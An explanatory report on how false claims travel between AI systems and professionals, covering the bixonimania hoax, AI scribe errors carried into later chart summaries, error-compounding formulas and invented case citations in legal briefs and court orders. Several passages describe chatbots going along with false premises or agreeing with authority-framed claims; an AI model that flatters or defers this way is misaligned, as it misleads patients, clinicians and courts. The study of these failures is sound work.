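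The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion, because the three collections contained different false claims. Some models endorsed forum myths such as rectal garlic and rumors about mammography. Widely shared myths also attract public corrections, which a model may have read during training. A recommendation that two physicians invented for a study has no public corrections, and they wrote it to fit the surrounding note. The cold milk advice might have been just as hard to catch in a forum post, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

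Clinical wording alone may not explain the gap, because models accepted few of the false claims in the vignettes, which physicians wrote and validated. Discharge notes could be more persuasive because of their hospital layout or the many correct statements around the false one, both of which the short vignettes lacked. A difference in the claims themselves could also explain the gap.

The rhetorical framings are better evidence because the claim stayed the same while the introduction changed. They most closely resemble a professional's signature. Saying that a senior clinician endorsed the recommendation raised acceptance from about 32% to 35%. This effect is small compared with the 37-point gap between notes and forum posts, although Miller calls it an "authority trap". The endorsement raised acceptance in the discharge notes and vignettes but made no material difference in the forum posts.

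Even this comparison changes the question as well as the endorsement. In Miller's examples, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether the model considers the statement correct. A model inclined to agree might answer yes to either question, which would count as catching the error under the neutral prompt but accepting it under the authority prompt. The researchers rephrased each framing several times to reduce the influence of particular words, but the effect of an endorsement would be clearer if the question stayed the same.

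Appeals to popularity instead lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. Miller suggests that models have learned to associate phrases such as "everyone knows" with bad reasoning. If so, a chatbot that removes "my whole family swears by this" from a patient's message also removes a cue that would have made the next model less likely to accept the claim.

A direct test of format would take one set of claims and write each as a forum post, a patient's message and a discharge recommendation, with and without a doctor's name. Reviewers would have to confirm that the versions differ only in style. Keeping the content the same is hard, because retelling can add to it, and most of the patients' versions of the retold exam questions in the previous section gained new medical details.

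The test would also need true claims. A model might, for example, accept 45% of false claims and 95% of true ones when they are written like a discharge note, but only 10% of false claims and 60% of true ones when they are written like a forum post. A researcher who tested only false claims would see that the model accepts fewer errors in the casual style, but not that it also rejects 40% of what patients correctly report.

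### An invented disease in a medical journal

A hoax by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, is a documented example of what happens when a false claim moves from one venue to another, which the benchmark can't show. While teaching students about language models, she noticed that few understood where the training data come from. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that she and her team invented a disease to find out whether chatbots would filter it out. They called it bixonimania and described it as pink, discolored eyelids caused by blue light. The name was a clue to doctors that the disease was fake, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

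In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The preprints' lead author was the fictional Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser".

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on April 26. Most of its abstract reads like that of an ordinary study, reporting that the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that a model detects it with 92% accuracy. A careful reader might notice that the abstract's "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which run from green to red. Someone who read only the abstract would miss the obvious jokes that come later. The results section states that "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgments thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

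*Bixonimania* (2024) followed on May 6 and presented a randomized trial. Its title mentions an "r-BS design", and its abstract reports a stronger effect in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", although the Fitzpatrick scale runs only from I to VI. The abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, while a table lists fifty in each. The main text calls the participants "made-up individuals", and the paper lists its funding as coming from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery".

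Chatbots were already describing the disease in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, so the chatbot may have gone along with a false premise, as models did in the drug-name experiment in the previous section. Others were to questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. These are stronger evidence that the hoax had reached the chatbots, because the user had not supplied the name.

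In November 2024 bixonimania appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing this result, the researchers described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, said that research into its mechanism was under way, and cited a reference.

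This sentence moved the claim from a preprint server, where a label above each paper warned that it was not peer-reviewed, to a journal. There, the claim had a numbered reference like every other and followed an account of screen time and eye strain in real patients, which the invented disease seemed to explain. Reviewers had approved the 250-patient study, but that does not mean that anyone opened each of its references.

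*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, after *Nature* asked about the disease. According to Futurism, the retraction notice identifies three irrelevant references in the article, including one to a fictitious disease. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on April 10 because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content", 23 months after posting it.

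### Documented and inferred links

The evidence that the hoax spread from the preprints through the chatbots to the journal is stronger for some steps than for others, although accounts often present it as one continuous chain.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The team published a fictional disease | Documented | The preprints and the team's account |
| Chatbots described it as real | Documented | Published answers from several chatbots |
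| The chatbots got it from the preprints | Inferred | The disease existed only in the team's material, which also included blog posts |
| A journal article presented it as real | Documented | The article and its retraction notice |
| The article's authors relied on AI for the reference | Inferred | Osmanovic Thunström's explanation |

According to the newsletter aicentral, AI training pipelines took in the preprints. Training can't explain answers given in April 2024, because the earlier preprint went online only on April 26 and developers don't retrain their models within days. A chatbot that searches the web could have found that preprint by the end of the month, or the blog posts that preceded it. Training is a more plausible explanation for later answers.

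Osmanovic Thunström attributes the citation in *Cureus* to researchers who let AI tools compile their references and don't check them. This may well be right, but the authors could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only its abstract, or copied the reference from somewhere else. Any of these would have produced the same sentence in the article. aicentral also reports that the journal's peer reviewers cited the preprints, but the citation is in the article's own discussion.

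If the authors did use a chatbot, they carried its claim from a conversation into a journal that other models read. If they didn't, the case still shows how a false claim can gain credibility by appearing in a journal, but it doesn't show that an AI system put the claim there. Either way, the original error was deliberate, so the hoax doesn't measure how often a chatbot's accidental mistakes reach journals.

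Journals have published jokes as fact without any apparent help from AI. Retraction Watch's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man with his heart in his abdomen. Its authors had plagiarized it from a roughly ten-year-old April Fools' joke, and one of them later admitted that the report was fake. A chatbot can make it quicker for a joke to end up as a citation.

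Chatbots were also inconsistent in correcting the bixonimania error. In March 2026, ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* described the disease as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. After *Nature* published its article in April, several chatbots began to give correct answers. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because by then a search for the word would find reports of the hoax. An invented disease that had received no publicity would be a better test of current models. The *Lancet Digital Health* figures don't show whether current models have better judgment either, because GPT-4o, the best general model in that benchmark, dates from 2024.

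In May 2026 a widely shared thread falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. According to aicentral, the number came from OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day, which has no particular connection to the disease. The real company figure made the false story about misinformation more believable.

### Why chatbots write in professional formats so easily

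A professional format is one of the easiest things for a language model to learn. Discharge notes repeat the same headings and stock phrases thousands of times, so a model becomes very good at reproducing them. But one woman's allergies are arbitrary facts, like the stranger's birthday in the first section, and the model can write a convincing allergy list without knowing them.

It takes years to learn to write like a doctor, and people who can do it have generally studied medicine. Clinical prose was hard to fake, so it was a useful sign of competence. A chatbot can write it for anyone, often without being asked to. Someone who types "summarize my history for my doctor" will probably get headings and medical terms.

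The same applies to research papers. In *Navigating the Peril of Generated Alternative Facts*, Sallam, Egger and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT-4 to produce a convincing study of an invented "Omega variant" of the coronavirus, with made-up data and 31 mutations in the gene for its spike protein. They wanted to show how easily this could be done.

A venue can add further credit automatically, for example through a citation count, which looks like the combined judgment of many researchers. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers invented a scientist at a fictional university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news under his name. They used simple prompts, asking first for an abstract and then for a matching introduction. Google Scholar, which counts citations across papers on the web, then listed him as the 36th most cited scientist in that field, although his citations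 came from one team using a chatbot.

### What a reader could check instead

A doctor can decide whether to believe a line in a summary by asking where it came from. A recorded allergy may be based on an observed reaction, a skin test or a patient's memory, and a chatbot can write the same two words for any of these or with no basis at all. Asking the patient "What happened when you took it?" would distinguish most of these cases in under a minute. For a test result, the doctor can check the laboratory's record. For the cold milk advice, she would have to find out who recommended it and whether it agrees with the standard treatment for bleeding.

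References are just as quick to check. Anyone who read the acknowledgments in the April preprint would have seen Starfleet Academy mentioned. Serious fabrications contain no such jokes, so a reader also has to check whether the institution exists, whether other groups have studied the disease independently, and whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. It also helps to check the journal's own site for a retraction, since a copy of the *Cureus* article saved before March 30, 2026 would not show one.

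Nobody has time to do this for every line. A doctor might reasonably start with claims that would change the treatment and have no source outside the summary, however well written they are. A signature can help if the doctor can call the colleague who signed the note and ask whether he examined the patient or copied the line from an earlier page.

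## AI-written hospital notes that other models read

At a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision at the visit was to stop the drug, but the ambient scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus."

A doctor who rereads the draft while she remembers the visit can correct that line in seconds. If she misses it and signs, the chart contains an instruction under her name that is the opposite of what she decided. She has passed on the error without copying or pasting anything, and the next program to summarize the chart may list tacrolimus among the patient's current drugs.

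In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at the same workshop, John Lee called this "laundered history" because the next AI summary treats the old error as confirmed. He added that a scribe's note can also feed the patient's problem list, disease registries and the hospital's analytics. Lee was warning of a risk and did not say how often it happens.

In *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice*, Vainder (2026), a pediatrician, describes the case of a patient's mother whose own doctor had begun using an AI scribe. When the woman requested her records for a specialist, she found breast cancer listed in her medical history. She had never had it, and her doctor had finalized the note without noticing the entry. The account is second-hand and doesn't explain how the diagnosis got there. The woman caught the error because a false cancer diagnosis is hard to overlook in one's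 own records, but she might not have questioned "possible heart failure".

### Errors in scribes' drafts

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check 450 notes, nearly all written by GPT-4, against transcripts of the consultations. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. The doctors judged that 84 of these could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, or about one for every five notes. In 56 cases the note contradicted the consultation, as the tacrolimus line did, and most of these contradictions were in the treatment plan.

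Doctors who wrote notes from the same kind of transcripts made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but left out less. All the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe, and most of the consultations were mock.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes comments on real visits that UCSF physicians typed into a scribe's feedback box. They left 467 comments across 50,123 visits. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 (18.5%) were about wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Others reported conditions that the patient did not have. These figures can't give an error rate because 415 of the 470 physicians never commented, one wrote 151 of the comments, and mistakes that doctors fixed without commenting aren't in the data.

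The style of the notes may also affect whether anyone can find an error later. Yazdany showed a treatment plan she wrote before she used a scribe, which explained why she wanted to reduce a lupus patient's steroids and what to do if the swelling returned. The scribe's version of such a plan was a list of drugs and doses. If a note says that tacrolimus caused serious side effects and then recommends continuing it, a careful reader can spot the contradiction, but a bare list wouldn't mention the side effects.

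### A study of 300 hospital records

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) measured the next step, where a model reads a chart that already contains AI-written text. The team took 300 admissions, one per patient, from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The records predate the use of language models in hospitals, so the team had added any AI text in the charts.

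Each receiving model read an admission's notes in order and wrote the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. The team compared this with the version the patient's doctor had written. They instructed the models to use only the notes and to keep every expression of doubt, such as "possible".

Seven models wrote the summaries. All were open-weight models that the team could run on its own computers, as its data agreement required. The main one was Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Another, Qwen3.8-27B, also wrote the AI text for the charts and scored the other models' summaries. It never scored its own, so some results cover only six models.

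The researchers changed the charts in two ways. To create *note bloat*, they inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. To create *diagnostic overcall*, they added a possible diagnosis that the record did not support and that a doctor would normally have left out. Liu and colleagues give an example of how a model might produce such a diagnosis. A doctor writes "local recurrence unlikely" because a cancer patient keeps asking about recurrence, and a model takes this to mean the doctor is actively considering it.

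### Why the added summaries did harm and rewording did not

A longer chart is harder to summarize, whoever wrote it. To separate the effect of length from that of authorship, the team made other versions of each chart that replaced the AI-written summaries with the same amount of text, either copied from the doctors' notes or taken from standard boilerplate. This text barely changed the output, while the AI-written summaries made it worse.

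In another version, Qwen reworded the copied notes but kept each finding and its degree of certainty. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the main model's ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the doctor's word sequence a summary reproduces.

| Comparison | 10% of record | 25% of record | 50% of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copies against the original copies | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
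| AI-written summaries against reworded copies | −0.28 | −0.59 | −0.92 |

The value in the first row is indistinguishable from zero, although the rewording was substantial. AI phrasing alone therefore did no measurable harm, and the damage came from the content of the summaries. All of these texts were in clinical prose, so we can't tell from this comparison whether clinical wording makes a claim more credible than casual wording.

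A likely reason is that the inserted summaries had already gathered findings from across the chart into one account, which the next model could reuse, including details that a doctor would have left out. The output fits this explanation. When AI summaries filled half the record, the main model made 5.4 more claims per summary than it did with copied notes. The share of claims that the doctor's version supported fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the share that contradicted it rose by only 0.6 points.

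The effect was small, about half the difference between two runs of the same model on the same chart. But the ROUGE-L score fell for all seven models, and Qwen did about as badly with its own summaries as Gemma did.

### How often an unsupported diagnosis came through

For the overcall test, Qwen first reworded a passage from each chart to make the control. It then added one diagnosis to the same passage as a possibility. The two charts were otherwise identical. Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as carried through only if it appeared in the summary of the altered chart and not in the control's.

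"Related" diagnoses often accompany the patient's main illness, and "unrelated" ones rarely do. The main model carried through 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The last column shows Qwen's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how accurately each model summarized the original charts.

| Receiving model | Related | Unrelated | Rated accuracy |
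|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

Of the six models, the two most accurate carried through the most overcalls and the least accurate carried through the fewest. A hospital that chose the model with the lowest carry-through rate here would get the least accurate summaries. Six models provide only weak evidence of a pattern, but a model that includes more of a chart plausibly includes more of its mistakes too.

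The length of the planted text mattered too. When Nemotron wrote the overcalls instead of Qwen, the main model's rates dropped to 10.2% and 8.3%. Nemotron typically added five or six words and Qwen 16, and edits of similar length were passed on at similar rates whichever model wrote them. A scribe that elaborates on a doubtful diagnosis may therefore make the diagnosis more likely to be passed on.

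The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is better than Lee's warning suggests, though a possible diagnosis can still lead to tests and treatment.

### The clinician's review and the unchanged scores

One of the researchers, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered chart. He agreed with Qwen's verdict on 22. He also judged that only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were overcalls, because most of the others were reasonable given the patient's record. Seven of the 14 had carried through to the summaries, and he thought five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. These figures can't be used to estimate the carry-through rate, because the team chose equal numbers of pairs with and without carry-through.

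Standard quality scores barely reflected the problem. The team compared summaries of altered and control charts on five measures, including ROUGE-L and ratings of accuracy and coverage. Across all models and both types of diagnosis, only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a detectable difference, and both differences were tiny.

Average scores can miss a false diagnosis because it changes so little of the text. Suppose a summary has 300 words and the false diagnosis takes up six of them, or 2%. If a quarter of summaries contain it, the average text changes by half a percent. A hospital that watches only average scores could install a new AI scribe, see no change, and conclude that it was safe. To find the false diagnosis, someone has to check for it specifically.

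The study has several limits. The researchers picked the diagnoses by billing code, and about 95% of Qwen's edits used the code's official title, which is not how doctors usually write. They tested no frontier models. They planted each diagnosis in a single note as a possibility, so the 24.6% figure may not apply to a firm instruction such as "Continue tacrolimus", which more clearly belongs in a summary of current treatment. They also ran only one pass, without feeding the new summaries back into the chart.

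### A formula for repeated passes

The formula in the first section covers one trip from a chatbot to a professional's system. A chart can go through many rounds, with each summary becoming material for the next. If E is the number of errors in the current version, a simple model is:

**E(next) = s × E + b**

Here s is the share of existing errors that survive a pass, and b is the number of new errors that the pass adds. The total stops changing when the errors removed equal the errors added, which happens when the total is b ÷ (1 − s). With s = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the total settles at 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 errors.

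| Passes | Starting with no errors | Starting with 5 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.70 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 3.77 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 |

The same process can therefore make a clean text worse and a bad text better. The result depends heavily on s. When s is 0.99, the total number of errors levels off at 20 instead of 2, and when s is 1, it never levels off because every new error stays.

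*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) directly estimates s for one kind of error. In this experiment, each model in a chain rewrote a complete work briefing with 12 facts for the next model. After six passes, a strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts, while a small one with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82%, depending on the format. Zeng then replaced a person's name with a wrong one partway through the small model's chains. Three passes later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of cases, which corresponds to an s of about 0.94 to 1 per pass. The error had no detectable effect on the other 11 facts.

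Nothing in the briefing indicated the right name, so even a perfect model could not have restored it. The same is true of the tacrolimus line if the chart contains no other evidence of the decision.

These values are far above the 24.6% in the hospital study because Zeng's models had to pass on everything, while a summarizer chooses what to include.

The formula also assumes that each version replaces the last, but a chart keeps its old notes. If one summary leaves out an overcall, the note that contains it is still there for the next summary. If five summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating the overcall, the chance that at least one would repeat it is about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because summaries of the same chart by the same model are not independent.

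### Chains that lose information

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news sentence was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, it was about a bus fined $50,000. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion.

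French preserved much more of the original than Thai did. Losses were worst when each round used several languages and randomly chosen models. In the most complex chains, only 5.4% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. The curve levels off, as the formula predicts, but only because almost no matching claims remained after the first ten rounds.

When the researchers removed nearly all randomness from the French chain, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Round-trip translations often stopped changing early, and repeated rephrasing sometimes entered a short cycle of near-identical versions. Errors in these chains stop increasing because the text stops changing. In the formula, s is then 1 and b is 0, so any existing errors remain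 permanently.

Larger models also lose content when the task is harder than copying. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 professions and asked for pairs of edits in which the second should exactly undo the first, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again. After 20 edits, the best models of spring 2026 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 96.8 after two edits, 86.6 after ten and 80.9 after 20.

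The formula fits Gemini's scores fairly well, with an s of about 0.92 per edit and an eventual loss of about 23%. The curve could flatten because the model repaired about 8% of its errors at each edit, or because the same edits came up repeatedly and a passage that is already wrong can't lose much more. Telling these apart would require following individual errors. The type of document also matters, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss.

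### When later models reduced the errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims. Three models took turns writing about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each saw the original question and all earlier answers. The study measured hallucination with a score from 0 to 1 that combines a comparison with reference facts and an AI judge's opinion. The score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the third.

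Part of this improvement may come from which model went last. LLaMA-3-70B's overall score is identical to the final score of the three-model chains, which suggests that it always went last in the main runs. In a test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when GPT-5.3 answered first. The earlier drafts therefore seem to have helped, but less than the main results suggest.

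From one model to the next, 35.2% of the claims the researchers tracked were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% remained wrong and 7.3% got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, so a low error count can mean that the text has lost information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the later models also deleted correct statements or made them wrong.

This corresponds to the falling column of the table above, where a text starts with more errors than it eventually has. Jamshidi and colleagues use an equation of the same form but add a term for uncertainty in the original prompt, so a vague request leaves some errors no matter how many models revise the answer. General knowledge can help a model correct errors about photosynthesis, but not errors about which drugs a particular patient was prescribed.

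An extra pass can also do harm. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, the 25 notes contained 25 serious hallucinations in total, compared with 4 for a prompt that produced the note directly. The two prompts differed in other ways, but the one with the extra step also did worse than the team's original prompt. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models gained nothing lasting from revising their own answers up to five times.

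### Errors that lead to more errors

In the formula, b is fixed, but an existing error can produce new ones. Since 2023, researchers have used the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model makes an early mistake and then supports it with false claims that it would identify as false if asked about them separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another within single answers from models of different sizes. An unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors, however. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Better models may therefore produce summaries that are usually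 clean but occasionally contain a cluster of related errors.

If errors in a chart had the same effect on the model that reads it, s in the formula could exceed 1. For example, if 90% of errors survived and every 100 errors led to 15 new ones on average, s would be 1.05 and the total would grow without limit. Zeng's wrong name didn't lead to new errors, but a name has few medical consequences. A false diagnosis can prompt a model to add an explanation and a treatment, as the models in Omar and colleagues' test did for conditions that don't exist.

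### The person between two passes

In nearly all of these experiments, text went from one model to the next without anyone reading it. The clinician in the hospital study judged the finished summaries but didn't edit the chart. In an actual clinic, a doctor can compare a summary with what the patient tells her, which is information none of the models had.

Even modest checking would help if the doctor did it every time. In the example with s = 0.9 and b = 0.2, if she removes a random 10% of all errors before filing each version, the total levels off at about 0.95 instead of 2. If she checks only the latest visit, and so removes 10% of just the new errors, the total levels off at 1.8. Most of the benefit comes from rereading old material, which a busy doctor has the least reason to do.

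This calculation is optimistic, because if she misses a plausible line once, she will probably miss it again. Lee also describes physicians who sign a scribe's note in five seconds between patients. Vainder finds short drafts safer because they are easier to review.

People can also make an error worse. The models in the hospital study almost never turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one, but a patient who reads "possible heart failure" may tell her next doctor that she has heart failure while the scribe is recording. None of these experiments measured how often this happens.

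A doctor who finds an error also has to correct it in the note it came from. If she deletes tacrolimus from today's summary but leaves the signed note as it is, the next model will read "Continue tacrolimus" again. If she amended the signed note with the date and the reason for stopping the drug, that model would have the correction as well as the mistake.

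## AI-generated legal research that passes from lawyer to lawyer to judge

A legal citation is much easier to check than a drug instruction in a patient's chart. "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Anyone with a legal database can look up the case on that page. A lawyer who files a brief in a US federal court also certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, as far as a reasonable inquiry can establish, existing law supports its arguments. Even so, invented cases have passed through several lawyers, and two of them ended up in a judge's order in Georgia.

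### The outline in Lacey v. State Farm

In April 2025, lawyers for Jackie Lacey sought internal documents from her insurer, State Farm, which claimed attorney-client privilege over them. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case), asked both sides for a short brief on whether he should inspect some of the documents himself. The path of the errors is unusually well documented because the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his later sanctions order with sworn statements from three of Lacey's lawyers.

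Two firms represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial due to start on April 14, the day the brief was due. He did some research with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and briefly with Google's Gemini. On April 9 he emailed an outline to two lawyers at K&L Gates without mentioning that he had used AI. An associate there turned it into a brief and added cases he had found and checked himself.

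About nine of the 27 citations in the filed brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were invented. Copeland said he couldn't tell whether the tools had produced the errors or he had made them while copying, but Wilner blamed AI.

The sworn statements and the firms' joint response show what each lawyer believed about the citations.

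| Step | Lawyer | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outline goes to K&L Gates, April 9 | Copeland | Whoever drafts the brief will check the cases |
| Outline becomes a draft, by April 11 | K&L Gates associate | Ellis George has already checked them |
| Senior review of the draft, April 12 | K&L Gates partner | The final preparation will include a check |
| Ellis George finalizes and files, April 13–14 | Copeland | Someone has completed the check |

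The unchecked citations therefore went back to the firm they had come from, now in a finished brief and mixed with cases that the associate had verified. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. The K&L Gates partner had worked with Copeland for years and did not doubt him. It was reasonable to trust a colleague's own research, but they didn't know that a chatbot had produced part of this research.

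K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI research tools unless they had special training, but this didn't stop AI-generated text from arriving by email from another firm. The associate couldn't have told the court that AI had been used, because nobody had told him.

### Why the corrected brief still contained invented material

Wilner looked up several of the cases because the brief had made him want to read them. He could not find a long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, a real case, and could not find *Booth v. Allstate* at all. At about 4 p.m. on April 14 he asked the lawyers to check these two citations. Two hours later they filed a new version of the brief without them, and the associate explained that the references had been "inadvertently included".

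Wilner wrote in his order that this version had "considerably more made-up citations and quotations beyond the two initial errors". The lawyers had left in about half a dozen AI errors from the original brief because Wilner hadn't mentioned them. He did not find that the lawyers had added new fakes while correcting the old ones.

The K&L Gates partner said he had been confident that the problem was limited to those two citations, and that the day's formatting and filing troubles had probably caused it. Unlike a typing mistake, which can be isolated, a citation to a case that doesn't exist means that nobody checked it, which puts every other citation from the same source in doubt.

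Fixing only the flagged errors was likely to leave others in the brief. If nine of 27 citations are wrong and a reader checks five at random, there is an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong citation, but on average the reader will find only 1.7 of the nine. A spot check can reveal that a brief is unreliable, but someone then has to check all of it. Wilner looked up cases that seemed to help Lacey, not a random sample. Invented quotations may be especially common among those cases, because a model can write a quotation to fit the argument exactly.

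The lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner demanded sworn explanations. They found another case that appeared not to exist, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, and several more inaccurate quotations. These checks weren't independent of one another. Copeland said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', and the three lists of corrections are nearly identical. All three cite page 477 for the point that should replace the fake *National Steel* quotation, though Wilner had found the sentence on page 483.

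Lacey's lawyers argued that the brief had described the law correctly even where its cases were fake. Wilner called this a "pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". It does help explain why the errors were hard to notice, since an experienced reader has no reason to suspect an invented case that supports a familiar rule. Wilner wrote that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included the false material in an order. He struck the briefs and ordered the two firms, but not Lacey, to pay $31,100. He also denied her any further access to the disputed documents, so she lost that dispute.

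### Two invented cases in a Georgia order

Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, describes a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court issued an order relying on two cases that don't exist. Nobody caught the fake cases before the judge ruled. The husband had notified his wife of the lawsuit by publishing a notice, and she later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The order denied her request.

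US trial judges often have the winning side's lawyer draft the order. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted this one, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Watkins, writing for the state's Court of Appeals, made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order, and could only speculate that the lawyer had used AI for her appeal brief. The cases most likely went from her earlier filing into her draft order, which the judge then signed, but the opinion does not establish this.

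The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's brief did not respond, and 11 of its 15 citations were nonexistent or irrelevant to the point they were cited for. One of the invented cases backed a request for attorney's fees. Watkins noted that such a high share of bad citations was consistent with the use of a general-purpose chatbot, citing research in which older models gave false answers to at least 75% of questions about a court's main ruling. This is weak evidence, because the research tested a different task and one brief isn't enough to identify the tool used to write it.

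The judge's signature gave the invented cases legal weight. When there is no transcript of the hearing, as here, a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The wife overcame that presumption because anyone could confirm that the cases did not exist. An order that misdescribed real cases might have been harder to challenge. The appeals court canceled the order, required a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the maximum.

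### Errors made in judges' chambers

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers reported errors. According to FedScoop, the errors included misquotations and references to parties who were not in the cases. In response to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, both judges explained what had happened in letters to the director of the federal courts' administrative office.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* explains that Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile public information from the docket, and that his chambers then issued an early draft of the order by mistake. The defendants asked for a correction,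 and he replaced the order three days after issuing it.

In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case involving the company CorMedix. Judge Neals (2025) says this violated his chambers' policy and the law school's. His chambers also mistakenly issued an early draft of the opinion on June 30, and he withdrew it after defense lawyers wrote to him on July 22. For about three weeks, other lawyers could have found the opinion and cited it.

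These letters are first-hand accounts, but the judges were explaining their own chambers' mistakes. Neither judge describes how an unreviewed draft got onto the docket. Wingate blames a lapse in human oversight and doesn't say which errors came from Perplexity.

| Ruling | Where the false material entered | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey (no order issued with it) | A lawyer's outline | The special master |
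| Shahid | Apparently the husband's filing | The wife |
| Wingate's order | A draft prepared in chambers | The defendants |
| Neals's opinion | An intern's research in chambers | Defense lawyers |

A judge can catch an error in a party's filing by looking up its citations before relying on them, and the other side usually has a chance to object before the ruling. But when the error starts in the judge's chambers, the parties see it only after the judge has ruled.

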